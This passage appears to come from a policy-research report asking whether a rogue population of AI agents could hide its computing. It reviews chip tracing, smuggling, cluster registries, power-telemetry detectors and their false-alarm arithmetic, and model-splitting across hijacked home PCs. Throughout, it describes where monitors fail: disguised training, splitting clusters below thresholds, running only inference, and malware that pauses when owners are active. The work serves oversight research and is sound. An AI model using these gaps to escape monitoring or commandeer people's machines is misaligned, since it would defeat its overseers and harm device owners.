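Nobody has such records for the chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten instead use an estimate by Epoch that traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million went to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Satellites could probably find a cluster one hundredth that size.

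"Traced" also overstates what is known here. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the ownership figures come from chip makers' disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports about big purchases. The figures show roughly how many chips a company bought, but not which building each chip is in, and nobody has checked serial numbers.

This is a smaller problem for estimating the total, because ownership is so concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. But if 1,000 chips went missing from a company with a million, no outside estimate would be nearly accurate enough to detect the 0.1 percent loss, though the company's own inventory might be.

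Governments could do better with access to sales records. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a scenario in which the United States and China work together to find every AI chip, using customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. If that is right, they would still miss about 300,000 of 20.2 million chips.

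### What smuggling shows about chip records

Chip smuggling comes closest to a real test of these methods. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, so sellers and officials have a legal reason to care where the chips go. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) nevertheless estimates that smugglers got between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing.

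Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of these chips. That is a little under half of the smuggled total if the median estimate is right, and less than a fifth at the top of the range. The range is so wide because the total, as with stolen cloud computing, has to include cases that nobody caught.

At 1 kilowatt each, 660,000 H100-equivalents would draw 660 megawatts, enough for 66 sites at the supposed detection limit of 10 megawatts. Some of those sites may well be visible from space, and outsiders can measure data centres in China. In November, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the computing capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 7 percent of Colossus 2's. But satellite images don't show whether a site's chips were smuggled or bought legally.

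American officials have also tried to track chips directly by hiding location trackers in some shipments of servers with Nvidia and AMD chips, either in the packaging or in the servers themselves, according to a Reuters report relayed by The Decoder. This can work for selected shipments, but tracking 20 million chips this way would be laborious.

A cheaper solution would be for chips to report their own locations. Scher and Thiergart think the basic protocols are fairly straightforward, but they warn that an owner could falsify the location and that current chips probably aren't secure enough to prevent it.

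The smuggling record is a discouraging precedent for finding a small rogue population, since 1,000 chips would be only about 0.15 percent of the median estimate. But people who handled the chips or the money do talk, and indictments and press investigations often depend on them. A private cluster also needs sellers, electricians and a landlord, any of whom might talk. Koopmanschap and Barten expect smaller sites to produce less of this kind of evidence too, because they employ fewer people.

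### Registering clusters of 16 chips

Some proposals would require owners to declare their clusters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict AI training. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison lists the agreement's threshold for monitoring a cluster as 16 H100s.

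That is the number of H100s in the two servers needed for one copy of a trillion-parameter model. Other proposals in the comparison would require a licence only at much higher thresholds of 10^17 or 10^18 operations a second, which is roughly 50 or 500 H100s in one-byte arithmetic. Thousands of agents could share a cluster of 500 H100-equivalents if it consisted of the newest racks.

A registry would make an undeclared cluster illegal in itself, though it couldn't force owners to be honest and a rogue AI population would hardly register. An inspector who found 200 unregistered H100s in a warehouse could shut them down without first proving that an AI was running them. The inspector couldn't prove that from the electricity meter or the chips' sales records.

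An owner could also divide a large number of chips into groups that are each too small to need declaring. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is behind the 16-chip proposal, discusses this possibility in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*. To stop small clusters from training a dangerous model together, its proposed agreement would also limit data exchange between unmonitored clusters to 25 gigabits a second. That is faster than almost any home internet connection but slower than the links between chips in an AI cluster.

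The speed limit would do little against a population that only runs inference. The 16-chip line would also miss some copies, because the 122-billion-parameter model described earlier needs just two H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer GPUs out of their analysis.

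## Can anyone tell what the chips are being used for?

Someone who can measure a chip's power draw closely can usually tell whether it is training a model or doing something else. This helps little against a rogue AI population, which could survive on inference alone. None of the studies described here shows how to tell a rogue operator's inference from anyone else's. Their methods also work only on chips that someone has already found and can monitor, so they are more useful to a cloud company or an inspector than to an analyst searching for unknown sites.

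### Why training looks different

A model produces a token by running a calculation from its input to its output, called a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, in which the chips work back through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error, and an optimizer update, in which they change the parameters. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) notes that inference includes neither step.

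The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Training on a token therefore uses about three times as much energy as inference, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). But a chip running inference on three times as many tokens would use about the same energy, so an observer also has to look at how the power changes over time.

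Chips that train a model together alternate between calculating and exchanging results, and they draw less power during the exchange. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham put the cycle at about one per second and the drop in power at roughly 30 percent. The chips stay in step because none can begin the next round until the slowest has finished.

That synchronisation makes a large training run easier to notice than a small one. If the power draw of one server typically varies by σ, then for *N* servers:

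variation in step = *N* × σ

variation when independent = √*N* × σ

A hundred synchronised servers vary 100 times as much as one, while a hundred independent servers vary only 10 times as much, because many of their ups and downs cancel out.

Measurements on real hardware fit this. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) recorded the power of H100 servers ten times a second while training an existing 70-billion-parameter model further. When they increased the number of GPUs from 8 to 64, the variation in power grew in proportion.

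Inference is less regular. Processing a prompt uses the chip's arithmetic units heavily, while generating the answer depends more on memory speed. Requests also constantly join and leave a busy server's batch, so there is usually no steady cycle. In Vercellino and colleagues' tests, a four-GPU server's power rose with the number of requests until it levelled off near 2.8 kilowatts, at about 25 prompts a second.

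Training also uses memory differently, because it has to store the results of the backward pass and the optimizer's data as well as the weights. How quickly memory fills up, and when it stops filling, can therefore help identify training.

### Nine readings from the chip

Nvidia's GPUs report their own telemetry, including memory use. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings once a second on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200, a data-centre chip newer than the H100. Of their 1,404 runs, 867 were training and 352 were inference. The other 185 included scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle GPUs.

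They used these examples to build a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. It used 30 seconds of readings to determine whether a GPU was training a model, and was right 98.2 percent of the time. It detected 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work as training. The results were almost the same with only five seconds of readings.

A single snapshot wouldn't have been enough to identify training. Rahman and Tajdari also tried 286 set-ups that involved no training, and 101 of them looked like training when judged by how much arithmetic they did per byte read from memory. The classifier did better because it also checked for changes and repetition over time.

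The classifier's accuracy depended on which GPUs its training examples came from. A classifier trained on readings from one data-centre GPU model was more than 90 percent accurate on the other data-centre models. Accuracy was lower between consumer cards and data-centre chips, and a classifier trained on a single consumer card was often less than 50 percent accurate on data-centre chips, which is worse than chance. But when the researchers trained the classifier on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it was at least 99.4 percent accurate every time, even on the laptop card. A cloud company with varied hardware could therefore probably use one classifier for all of it.

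The tests covered single servers with up to eight GPUs, but did not include a server handling many users' requests at once. This omission matters because commercial AI services work that way, and a large group of agents sharing one model would too.

An observer also has to trust the readings. A cloud company normally controls the software that collects them, but an inspector visiting someone else's cluster does not. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this problem by clamping a current sensor around the power cables of an H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even on models it had not been trained on. But they tested only one GPU, and someone would need physical access to install the sensor and would have to protect it from tampering.

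Both studies also tested attempts to disguise training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught only 43 percent of the hardest kind of disguise when it had no examples of that kind, but caught all of it once they added some examples. In Gargiulo and Kulp's hardest case, the detection rate fell to between 48 and 88 percent, depending on the model, but an extra test for the optimizer update raised it to at least 98 percent. Both methods did well against disguises the researchers had already studied, but a real operator might invent a new one.

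### One meter for a whole building

A sensor on every chip would be expensive and intrusive, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham asked whether a single meter on a data centre's power supply would be enough. They had no measurements from a real data centre, so they used a simulation. In each five-minute trace, one large job, either training or inference, accounted for 90 percent of the peak power used for AI.

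Their detector looked for the once-a-second cycle and followed it if it sped up or slowed down. With a 1 percent false-alarm rate, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs. A simpler test for a fixed rhythm detected 98 percent of runs when the cycle was steady, but only 23 percent when it drifted moderately.

The meter needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent. An electricity company's ordinary records would be far too coarse, since a meter that reported an average every 15 minutes would blend about 900 cycles.

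Disguise made detection harder here as well. With the worst-case disguise, the detector missed 73 percent of five-minute traces, but over a full day it still caught 87 percent of the runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run. In a small-scale experiment, that disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to train a model to the same standard.

The weakest part of the study is its simulated inference. Kimpson and colleagues based their simulated training on published measurements, but designed the simulated inference themselves and have not checked it against real power readings. The false-alarm rate depends on what legitimate work looks like, so it could be quite different in a real data centre. They mention that some legitimate inference has a regular cycle too, for example when a company processes a large batch of documents overnight or uses a group of servers only for reading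 prompts.

The method also suits large training runs better than small ones. The simulated data centre always had four small training runs in the background, each drawing a little over 1 percent of the peak power, and the detector was supposed to ignore them. A rogue population using a small part of a big data centre to make modest improvements to its model could easily be ignored too. On a single GPU, which has no other chips to exchange results with, the training cycle changed the power draw by only about 0.4 percent.

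### About 300 wrong flags for every right one

Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 tenants (customers renting its chips) and one of them is of interest. The company uses a detector that catches 98.9 percent of the tenants it is meant to catch and wrongly flags 3.06 percent of the rest. The share of its flags that are correct is

correct share = (*p* × *d*) / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

where *p* is the share of tenants of interest, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. With *p* = 0.0001, *d* = 0.989 and *f* = 0.0306, the answer is about 0.0032. The company would flag about 306 innocent tenants and, almost certainly, the one it wanted, so about 0.3 percent of its flags would be correct.

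In Rahman and Tajdari's study, 97.4 percent of the detector's flags were correct, because well over half of the runs were training. If almost none of a company's customers were training, a much larger share of the same detector's flags would be wrong.

The example uses the study's rates only for illustration, because Rahman and Tajdari measured them on 30-second stretches of readings, not on tenants. A day contains 2,880 such stretches, so at a false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent, an innocent tenant watched all day would set off about 88 false alarms. A company would have to combine many readings before it flagged anyone. That should reduce false alarms, but nobody in these studies tested by how much for real customers.

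The table shows how low the false-alarm rate would have to be, with the other numbers unchanged.

| False-alarm rate per tenant | Innocent tenants flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 3.06% | 306 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 50% |

For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 300 times lower than in the study. The flags could still be useful, because they would narrow the search from 10,000 tenants to about 307. The company could check those tenants against its payment records and abuse complaints. But it normally can't read its customers' work, so many of those investigations would end without a clear answer.

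### Inference among everyone else's inference

The example assumes that the tenant of interest is doing what the detector is designed to detect. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier and Kimpson and colleagues' meter are both designed to detect training, with inference classed as innocent. If rogue tenants only ran inference and their readings resembled those of other customers, the first detector would have a 3.06 percent chance of flagging each one, the same as for any innocent tenant. A flagged tenant would then be no more likely to be rogue than one picked at random.

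A population that improved its own model would do some training, but perhaps not much. In the Prime Intellect project described earlier, about 80 percent of the computing was inference, so the detectors would have to find the other 20 percent.

Changes in power draw over the day and week are one possible clue. Vercellino and colleagues simulated a 1-megawatt data centre that answered people's requests, using records of demand for Microsoft's AI services. Its power draw rose after 9 in the morning, fell after 10 at night and was lower at weekends. A population of agents doesn't sleep, so its power draw might stay level.

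A busy commercial service might also have a steady load. When the simulated servers were in use 20 percent of the time on average, the highest power draw of the year was 1.79 times the average. At 80 percent it was only 1.21 times, because most of the servers were already busy. Companies also run their own coding agents overnight. A steady load might justify a closer look at a customer who claims to run a chatbot for office workers in one city, but it would be weak evidence about customers in general.

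*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that training and inference may also become harder to tell apart as their computing patterns converge. It adds that most proposals for monitoring chips concern training, so there is still no comprehensive framework for governing the computing used in inference.

### Checking the work against a declaration

Another approach is to ask operators what they are running and look for anything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 with a current sensor. The operator declared that the chip would be reading prompts, generating tokens or sitting idle. Kimpson recorded examples of these three activities, but none of AI training, and used them to build a detector that flagged anything different.

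It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the recordings that contained training, including disguised training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It also raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but this is weaker evidence of a low false-alarm rate because the GPU was active for only about half an hour of that time.

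Unlike the other detectors, this one could in principle notice undeclared inference. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the examples, the detector flagged all prompt reading, because it puts a different load on the chip from generating tokens. The detector also raised an alarm almost constantly while the GPU did work unrelated to AI. So if an operator declared that a server was idle or running weather simulations when it was actually running a language model, this kind of check might well reveal it.

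An alarm would mean only that the work was undeclared. The detector gave similar scores to training and to work unrelated to AI, so an inspector would still have to find the cause, which might be an honest mistake or a new program the operator forgot to declare.

The declared work also has to be fairly predictable. Kimpson tested just one small model, with 168 million parameters, yet when the examples were all recorded on a single day, the detector flagged 29 percent of the same work on other days. Recording over several days largely solved that problem. A cloud company would have a harder time because its customers may run new software every week and have never had to declare any of it.

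Prompt reading also causes trouble for training detectors. Kimpson ran two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on the new recordings. One classified all of the prompt reading as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4 percent of the time but missed one of the disguised training runs completely. Coding agents often read long histories, so a company using the first version might flag many of them, whoever controlled them.

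A rogue population would be hardest to catch on a server whose owner had truthfully declared that it ran a language model for agents, because the rogue agents would also be reading prompts and generating tokens. Kimpson did not test whether the detector could distinguish one language model from another. Even if it could, the rogue agents might be using the same open-weight model as the server's legitimate customers.

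## Can a capable model run on scattered consumer devices?

A gaming PC can run a fairly capable model alone, and several PCs can run a much larger one together over the internet, but slowly. In the tests of large split models described here, each user got between 0.3 and 6 tokens a second, while the agent benchmark described earlier requires at least 20 or 30. Scattered home machines would therefore suit a population of small models much better than one of very large models.

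### A whole model on every machine

The simplest arrangement is to keep a complete copy of a small model on each machine. The machines don't have to exchange data while they generate text, so a slow home connection matters little.

The main limit is the graphics card's memory. Large gaming cards such as Nvidia's RTX 3090 and 4090 have 24 gigabytes. One model in the self-replication study described earlier has 35 billion parameters, which would take up 17.5 gigabytes if compressed to half a byte each. Compressing a model this far can make it less capable. The card's remaining 6.5 gigabytes would hold the histories of about three agents, if each needed the 1.9 gigabytes estimated earlier for 27,000 tokens.

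In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory, could run models that matched the best available 6 to 12 months earlier. The card cost less than $2,500. If that lag still holds in late 2026, one card can run models about as good as the best available sometime between late 2025 and mid-2026.

The lag in ordinary use may be longer because, according to Epoch, developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. Open-weight models of any size have trailed the frontier by about four months in 2026. Limiting each copy to one card might therefore put a population another two to eight months behind, but subtracting one lag from the other gives only a rough guide because they come from different years and measures.

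A market for this kind of computing is starting to appear. In *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, Lin and Zhang (2026) propose a network in which people sell inference on their idle GPUs to strangers. They expect it to start with models that fit on a single consumer card and jobs that can wait a few seconds, such as summarising documents, labelling data and running background tasks for agents.

A home card also needs to serve several users at once to cover its electricity. At the published prices of BeeNet, an early network of this kind, the owner earns 5.6 cents per million tokens. If a 350-watt card generated 100 tokens a second for one user, electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost 7.8 cents per million tokens, so the owner would lose money. If it generated 400 tokens a second, shared among several users, the electricity would cost only 1.9 cents per million. These speeds are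 assumptions, not measurements.

BeeNet answered all 31 of Lin and Zhang's experimental requests. But every answer carried the same label for a cluster of RTX 4090s, so the test gives no evidence about machines in independent owners' homes.

### A large model in pieces

A language model passes each token through a series of layers. In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds a group of consecutive layers, called a stage. The first machine runs its layers and sends the result to the second, and so on until the last one produces the next token. Each transfer from one machine to the next is called a hop.

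Engineers can also divide the arithmetic inside each layer, but the machines then have to combine their results before starting the next layer. Chen, Duan and colleagues consider this unsuitable for the internet and confine it to GPUs in a single server or with similarly fast links (*Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, 2026).

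At half a byte per parameter, the 122-billion-parameter model discussed earlier takes up 61 gigabytes and needs at least three 24-gigabyte cards. A trillion-parameter model takes up 500 gigabytes and needs at least 21 of those cards, which would leave only 4 gigabytes in total for working memory. With 8-gigabyte cards, the smaller model needs at least 8 and the larger at least 63.

Some consumer machines have much more memory available for AI because the processor and graphics chip share it. *Cascadia* (2026) cites a guide from the chip maker AMD to running a trillion-parameter model on four of its Ryzen AI Max+ machines. At half a byte per parameter, each machine would hold about 125 gigabytes of the model. But the user has to list the machines by hand, and the set-up has no way to find new ones or keep spare copies. This makes it more like a small dedicated cluster than a network of scattered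 home PCs.

### Why each token takes so long

A model needs its last token as input for the next one, so an agent normally has to wait for each token to pass through every stage:

tokens per second for one agent ≤ 1 / (number of stages × delay per hop)

With ten stages and a delay of 50 milliseconds per hop, each token takes at least half a second, however fast the GPUs are. One agent therefore gets at most two tokens a second and needs more than eight minutes to write 1,000 tokens. With 21 stages, the limit is just under one token a second.

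Measured speeds can be much lower. Petals, an early system for sharing large models among volunteers, ran BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, on consumer GPUs at about one token a second (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, *Petals*, 2022).

A year later, Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues tested Petals in more detail in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023). BLOOM produced 0.83 tokens a second for a single user on 14 personal and university servers in Europe and North America.

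They also tried an arrangement very close to the ten-stage example, with ten RTX 3090s and a simulated round trip of 100 milliseconds, or about 50 each way. When ten people used it at once, each got 0.34 tokens a second. Cutting the round trip to less than 5 milliseconds raised that to 1.05, so the longer delay had reduced each user's speed by about two-thirds.

Petals was still much faster than running BLOOM on one gaming card. A computer can keep a large model in its ordinary memory and load a few layers at a time onto the card, but it has to reload the whole model for every token. On an RTX 3090, that took about 23 seconds per token.

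Newer hardware speeds up the calculations but not the transfer of data between machines. Chen and colleagues split a 30-billion-parameter model across three RTX 5090s, first in one data centre and then in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. Sending data between the machines took 18 percent of the time in the data centre and 57 percent across the three states.

Speculative decoding can get around the one-token-at-a-time limit. A small model guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. In *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets*, Berenbaum and Venkatachalam (2026) ran a 70-billion-parameter model on four Intel PCs. It generated 1.74 tokens a second without speculative decoding and 5.42 when the small model guessed ten tokens ahead. Each pass then produced about 7.5 tokens on average but took longer, so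 the speed only tripled.

A similar gain would raise the limit in the ten-stage example from two tokens a second to about six. The gain depends on the text, because guesses are right more often for predictable writing such as code. The four PCs were also in Intel's cloud rather than in people's homes, and one of the two researchers works for Intel.

### More agents, but not faster ones

Batching helps a split model for much the same reason as in a data centre. A message takes about as long to travel between two cities whether it carries data for one agent or for 32, if the connection has enough capacity. A pass that produces one token for each of 32 agents therefore takes only a little longer than a pass for one agent. Total output rises, but each agent still waits for every hop.

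The machines can also work on several batches at once. While the second machine processes one batch, the first can start on another. This keeps the GPUs busier without shortening any token's path through the model.

Chen and colleagues' system, BloomBee, takes advantage of both. They designed it for high total output rather than short waits, and suggest using it for jobs such as processing large collections of documents. On an A100 and two gaming cards in California, New Jersey and Canada, it generated 108 tokens a second for a batch of 32 requests, or 3.4 per request. Petals generated 89 tokens a second in total on the same machines.

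| System and model | Machines | Requests at once | Total tokens a second | Tokens a second for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petals, BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | 14 servers on two continents | 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Petals, BLOOM, 176 billion | Ten RTX 3090s, simulated delay | 10 | 3.4 | 0.34 |
| BloomBee, LLaMA, 30 billion | Three GPUs in the US and Canada | 32 | 108 | 3.4 |
| Intel PCs, Llama 3.1, 70 billion | Four PCs in Intel's cloud | 1 | 5.42 | 5.42 |
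| Intel PCs, Llama 3.1, 70 billion | Four PCs in Intel's cloud | 2 | 6.43 | 3.21 |

The models and networks differ too much for the table to rank the systems. In the last two rows, adding a second user raised total output by 19 percent but gave each user about 40 percent less than the single user had, although the four PCs weren't quite the same in both rows.

A large batch also needs more bandwidth. In BloomBee's tests, a batch of 32 requests meant sending about 416 kilobytes over each hop, or 13 kilobytes per request. Sending that much data takes about 56 milliseconds at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second. A batch of 320 requests would take more than half a second per hop, so every agent would slow down. Compression can help, but it takes time and doesn't reduce the distance the data has to travel.

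Another way to save time is to use fewer hops. In *Parallax*, Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe a system that splits each copy of a model over as few GPUs as possible and keeps them in the same region. They tested it with a 32-billion-parameter model on five RTX 5090s and two RTX 4090s. The system's largest improvement over HexGen, an older system, was from 0.11 to 0.40 completed requests a second.

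Parallax is meant for volunteers' computers, and the paper's abstract refers to "real volunteer nodes." But the test machines were in data centres, with an average delay of 10 milliseconds between them. Home connections would probably be slower and less consistent, so a network of home PCs may perform worse than the test machines did.

None of these tests used text as long as a typical coding agent's history. Most of the BloomBee tests used 128 tokens, the Petals speed tests used up to 2,048, and the longest Intel test generated 4,096. The agents in the benchmark described earlier averaged about 27,000 tokens of input.

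At BloomBee's 13 kilobytes per token, sending a history that long over one hop would take 351 megabytes, or about 47 seconds at 60 megabits a second. The machines would then store their intermediate results, so they wouldn't have to reprocess the whole history for every token. But the agent would wait a long time before its first token, and if a machine left, its replacement would need the data again.

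### When machines switch off

If a machine running a whole small model switches off, the agents on it stop, but agents on other machines keep running. A model split across several machines stops when one of them switches off, unless another machine has the missing layers.

Suppose each home machine is available 90 percent of the time and goes offline independently of the others. Ten machines would all be available at once only 35 percent of the time (0.9^10), and 21 machines only 11 percent.

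Spare copies of each stage would help a lot. Lin and Zhang calculate that if three machines are each available 90 percent of the time, at least one will be available 99.9 percent of the time. A 21-stage model with three machines for every stage could then run about 98 percent of the time, but it would need 63 cards instead of 21.

They also warn that failures aren't really independent. People in the same time zone may all turn off their computers at night, and a power cut can take out several spares at once. Their proposed network would spread the copies over different power and internet connections and keep a few reliable machines in reserve.

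When a machine drops out halfway through an answer, the results stored on it are lost. Petals therefore keeps a copy on the user's computer of the data sent to each stage. If a server fails, another server with the same layers can use the copy to rebuild the lost results, so the system doesn't have to restart the answer.

Borzunov and colleagues tested this with a smaller model by simulating failures. When 1 percent of transfers between stages failed, Petals processed 2.17 tokens a second over a 1,024-token text, compared with 10.7 when none failed. A system that restarted after every failure didn't finish within an hour.

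If no other machine has the missing layers, a machine has to download them. A third of the 122-billion-parameter model is about 20 gigabytes, which takes about 27 minutes to download at 100 megabits a second. Tong and colleagues report that Parallax can work out a new arrangement for 256 GPUs in less than 10 milliseconds, but that doesn't include the time to load the model. They don't report speeds from a test in which machines left.

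All of these systems are also designed for owners who want to take part. The researchers used their own machines, rented ones or servers whose owners had agreed to help, and could usually count on them staying on during a test. The owner of a hijacked PC may turn it off at any time or start a game that needs the graphics card. A botnet would therefore probably run more slowly than the table shows, and none of the tests shows how long it could keep a split model running.

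Lin and Zhang point out that the owner of an ordinary home machine in their network can read the prompts it receives. If a rogue population of agents ran on volunteers' machines, a suspicious volunteer could therefore see what the agents were doing.

### How many suitable cards are there?

The number of suitable graphics cards in people's homes is much less certain than the amount of memory a model needs. One way to estimate it is to multiply the number of gaming PCs in use by the share with enough graphics memory. Surveys of gamers' hardware can help estimate that share, but they cover only people who agree to take part, and the number of PCs is also uncertain.

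If 100 million to 200 million gaming PCs are in use, and 1 to 5 percent of them have a card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, there are 1 million to 10 million suitable cards. These inputs are assumptions, not survey results, so the estimate is only illustrative.

Smaller models could run on many more machines. Berenbaum and Venkatachalam ran an 8-billion-parameter model at about 25 tokens a second on a laptop without a separate graphics card. That is fast enough for one agent, but a model this small would be much less capable than one that needs a 24-gigabyte card.

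The total number of cards also matters less than how many are available at the same time. If there were a million suitable cards and 1,000 of them were available at once, those 1,000 could run 1,000 copies of the 35-billion-parameter model. With three cards for every stage, they could run only 111 copies of the 122-billion-parameter model or 15 copies of a trillion-parameter one. Agents using the largest model would probably also get the fewest tokens a second.

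## What traces does AI computing on hijacked home machines leave?

AI computing on hijacked home machines would leave almost no trace on the electricity grid, but plenty on the machines themselves and sometimes on the network between them. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern inference, warns that many small deployments could together rival a frontier one "without any single deployment crossing a detectability threshold." This is roughly true of electricity use but much less true of software, because the machines in a botnet usually run the same code, and an investigator with one copy knows what to look for on the others.

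With no confirmed case to study, the evidence comes from arithmetic and from crimes that use the same machines, mainly cryptojacking.

### Thirty megawatts in 100,000 homes

If 100,000 hijacked gaming PCs each drew an extra 300 watts while running a model, together they would use 30 megawatts, enough for about 30,000 H100-equivalents. Satellite analysts can probably find a single building that draws a third as much power. But spread across the United States, where electricity demand averages roughly 480 gigawatts, the same 30 megawatts would be about 0.006 percent of demand.

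Looking at a smaller part of the grid doesn't make the extra load easier to detect. If one home in 1,000 has a hijacked PC, a substation that supplies 10,000 homes powers ten of these PCs. They add 3 kilowatts to an average load of about 12 megawatts.

The trace is much larger inside each home. A PC that runs the model all day uses an extra 7.2 kilowatt-hours (0.3 kilowatts × 24 hours). That would raise an average American home's consumption, about 29 kilowatt-hours a day, by about a quarter. It would nearly double the consumption of an average British home, which uses only 7 or 8 kilowatt-hours a day, partly because most homes there burn gas for heating.

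Whether that stands out depends on how much a home's consumption normally varies. If the American home's varies by 8 kilowatt-hours from day to day, because of air conditioning and laundry, the extra 7.2 gives a *z* of 0.9, which is an ordinary day. If the British home's varies by 2, *z* is 3.6. (Both variations are invented for illustration.)

An electricity company with daily meter readings could average them over a month. If each day's use varied independently, the variation in the American home's average would shrink from 8 kilowatt-hours to about 1.5 (8 / √30), and *z* would rise to 4.9. In practice hot days come in runs, so *z* would be lower, but the company could still detect a lasting rise of this size.

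Home electricity use also rises when people buy electric cars, have babies or start working from home. If 2 percent of 100 million homes had a similar rise for reasons like these, the company would flag about 2 million homes without a hijacked PC. Even if it also caught all 100,000 hijacked PCs, fewer than 5 percent of its flags would be correct. It would do worse with PCs that ran the model for only eight hours a day, since each would add just 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day.

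Heat is also a poor clue from outside. A house can lose several kilowatts of heat on a cold day, and a thermal camera overhead couldn't distinguish the PC's 300 watts from the heat of the radiators.

### What the owner might notice

The owner is more likely than the electricity company to notice the computing. A graphics card drawing 300 watts gives off heat and needs its fans, so a PC that is warm and loud when nobody is using it is suspicious. Running the card around the clock would also add about $37 a month to the electricity bill, at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour.

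Cryptojacking, the hijacking of computers to mine cryptocurrency, is a good test of whether people would notice AI computing on their hijacked home machines, since it uses the same graphics cards for long periods. *STRIKE* lists slower performance and a shorter hardware lifespan among the effects of cryptojacking, but says that it often goes unnoticed for long periods.

Some miners are easier to notice because they make the computer unstable. The security company Trellix analysed one that spread through pirated software in late 2025. The miner was designed to run as fast as possible, "often destabilizing the victim system," according to The Hacker News' *Wormable XMRig Campaign Uses BYOVD Exploit and Time-Based Logic Bomb* (2026). An owner whose computer keeps crashing will probably look for the cause or pay someone else to.

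Microsoft (2026) describes a mining campaign that would have been harder for owners to spot. The mining stopped when the owner was using the graphics card, so slow games would have been a poor clue. The attackers imitated the websites of hardware-monitoring tools and similar programs, which appeal to people with powerful graphics cards. Microsoft thinks they cared more about the value of each machine than about the number they infected.

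AI inference would disrupt the owner's use of the PC more than mining does, because it needs more memory. Many mining programs need only a few gigabytes, but a 35-billion-parameter model and its agents' histories can nearly fill the memory of a large gaming card. A game started while the model was loaded might stutter or fail to open. The PC's performance monitor would also show graphics memory nearly full with no game running, though few people check.

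### What security software can see

Security software runs on the machine itself, so it can detect files and programs that the electricity company can't. Microsoft says its Defender software detected and blocked activity from the campaign against gaming PCs. Its researchers also found more than 150 malicious websites and nine versions of one malicious file. Microsoft sells Defender, so it has a commercial interest in reporting that the software worked. It also doesn't say how many PCs the attackers infected, so readers can't work out what share Defender caught.

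Industry figures on cryptojacking often don't show how many machines were infected. *STRIKE*, for example, repeats a report by Symantec, another security company, that incidents grew by 8,500 percent between 2017 and 2018.

A language model on a PC is also less suspicious than a miner. Security products commonly treat mining software as unwanted, and the attackers in Microsoft's case used three existing mining programs that a security company could already recognise. But many people run open-weight models on their own gaming PCs for fun or work, with the same free software that a hijacker might use, so a security product that blocked this software would annoy a lot of customers.

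How the software got onto the machine is better evidence. If a program arrived without the owner's knowledge, starts by itself and gives a stranger remote access, it is malicious whether it mines coins or runs a model. Bollinger and colleagues note that monitoring in the core of the operating system can record file access and new processes even if an agent alters its own logs. Reading those records requires privileged access to the machine, which in a home usually only the owner or the owner's security company has.

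### What the internet provider can see

An internet provider would be unlikely to notice a PC running a whole small model, but it might well notice one running part of a large model.

Researchers have had some success detecting cryptocurrency mining from network traffic. *Performance analysis of common browser extensions for cryptojacking detection* (2025) cites another study's claim of a 98 percent detection rate using packet analysis. As with the training detectors, the share of flags that are correct would also depend on the false-alarm rate and on how few homes have a miner.

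According to *Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining* (2025), good results have been reported for network detectors of cryptomining, but the detectors are limited to the pool format they were trained on. They probably wouldn't work on AI inference, which has no need to report to a mining pool (a group of miners that share their proceeds).

The first trace of inference would be the model download. The 35-billion-parameter model is a 17.5-gigabyte file, which takes about 23 minutes to download at 100 megabits a second. The file is far larger than a mining program but smaller than many new games, and gaming PCs download games all the time.

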